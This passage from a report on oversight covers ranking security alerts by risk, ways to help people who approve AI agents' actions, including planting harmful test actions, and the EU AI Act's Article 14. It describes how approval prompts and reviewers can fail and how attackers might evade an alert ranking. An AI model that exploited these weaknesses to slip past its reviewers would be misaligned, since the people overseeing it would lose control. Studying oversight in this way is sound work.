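None of these tests involved analysts, so they don't show whether people work better with a sorted list. Ndichu and colleagues surveyed 87 studies of AI for alert screening and found that only a small share had tested a system in real operations.

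### Ranking alerts by risk

Software can rank alerts instead of dismissing them, as it does for the Delphi group's reviewers. Many security centres do this with risk-based alerting, which scores an alert partly by what else has happened on the same machine. A crashed document reader, a new user account and a large outgoing transfer may each be harmless, but together they suggest an intruder.

*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, September 2026) tested the method on eight sets of alerts, one from a real company and the rest from simulated networks. It scored alerts on five features: the severity of the rule that raised the alert, how many alerts came close together, how many different kinds these included, how rare the alert's own kind was, and how irregular its timing was. For each set, it combined the scores using weights chosen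 on the other seven.

The combined score ranked a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one 92 percent of the time on average, compared with 72 percent for severity alone. In one set, only 44 of 9,186 alerts came from an attack. An analyst who read the top tenth of the combined ranking would have found 43 of them, along with more than 870 false alerts. The top tenth ranked by severity would have included about 29 of the 44.

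Ranking by rarity did no better than chance across the eight sets, and in some it almost exactly reversed the correct order. Attacks are rare, but one attack can set off thousands of identical alerts. In the same simulated attack that Tsegai and colleagues used, web-server errors from the attack arrived in two dense bursts, while harmless alerts about mail logins were spread through the day. Within any short period, a mail login was the rarer alert, so it scored higher. The intruder in Illinois who set off nearly all of the alerts linked to successful attacks could have caused the same problem.

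The best results also required waiting, because the software counts what happened both before and after an alert. A score based on the surrounding hour is ready only after half an hour, and one based on the surrounding day only after twelve hours. When the researchers used earlier alerts alone, the average fell from 92 to 75 percent, barely better than severity. They call the loss manageable, but it removes most of the advantage over severity for an attack that someone must stop within minutes. Leaving out rarity and timing, the two features that used a full day, gave an average of 93 percent, so a centre that can wait half an hour loses little.

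An attacker who knows how the ranking works can try to evade it, for example by waiting several hours between steps so that the alerts no longer appear related. Uetz and colleagues doubt that this would be easy, because one step often triggers several rules at once. They did not test the ranking with analysts, and they note that people who distrust it may keep checking the low-ranked alerts.

### Helping the reviewer

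*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists more than 20 ways to support people who oversee agents. The software could have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, or it could group related actions so that reviewers can judge them together. It could also automatically check anything that doesn't need human judgement. Other proposals concern how the work is organised. They include requiring breaks, rotating people between tasks, and not giving the review to someone who benefits when the agent finishes quickly.

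The paper tests none of these proposals, though some have support from other kinds of work. For example, rest breaks helped Mackworth's observers, but his half-hour interval may not suit approval prompts. The paper also cites early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce their over-reliance on AI, so a company judging such a system by user satisfaction might remove it. It presents a few measures as new ideas, including a check on whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise.

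A company could also test its reviewers by planting actions that they ought to reject, much as airports project weapons into X-ray images. If a reviewer answers 100 prompts a day and one real action in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer would see a harmful action about once every ten working days. If the company planted one a day, it would have 60 results in about three months. A reviewer who caught 48 of them would have an estimated hit rate of 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 68 to 88 percent. The software would have to discard each planted action even if the reviewer approved it.

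The paper proposes using missed test cases to decide when someone needs a break or more training. It also warns that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the results to rate staff. A reviewer who expects to be rated may reject more actions to be safe, which would raise the measured hit rate and slow everyone's work. As with any staged test, the results cover only the kinds of harm someone thought to plant.

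To learn what reviewers need, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI model's grading of student tests (*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 2025). Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the mistakes the model tended to make or to concentrate on borderline cases.

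Workshop participants also wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other reviewers. Faas and colleagues turned these into 12 considerations for designing oversight screens. The workshops ended with paper mock-ups, so they show what reviewers would like but not whether they would catch more errors. Reviewers who concentrate on known weaknesses could even be more likely to miss an unfamiliar error.

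Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that oversight should not depend on one person watching one output. In their framework, one person might correct individual outputs while others look for patterns over days or weeks and change the system. With approval prompts, those others could remove the prompt for a command that people always approve, or find that several reviewers approved the same harmful command. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which a record of 10,000 approvals does not show.

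### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, broadly those that can affect safety, health or fundamental rights. According to the summary in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, disregard, override or reverse that output, and intervene in the system's operation. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.

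Knowing about a bias does not remove it. The drivers on the test track knew about the automation's limits, and some still crashed. A warning about automation bias may likewise do little to help a reviewer on the two-hundredth prompt of the day. An approval prompt lets a person stop an action but may not give them the time or information to recognise that they should. The paper criticises such rules for listing what overseers must be able to do with little attention to whether people can do it at every decision.

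The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, so an agent that edits a company's own code will often fall outside it, even if the agent can delete the company's data.
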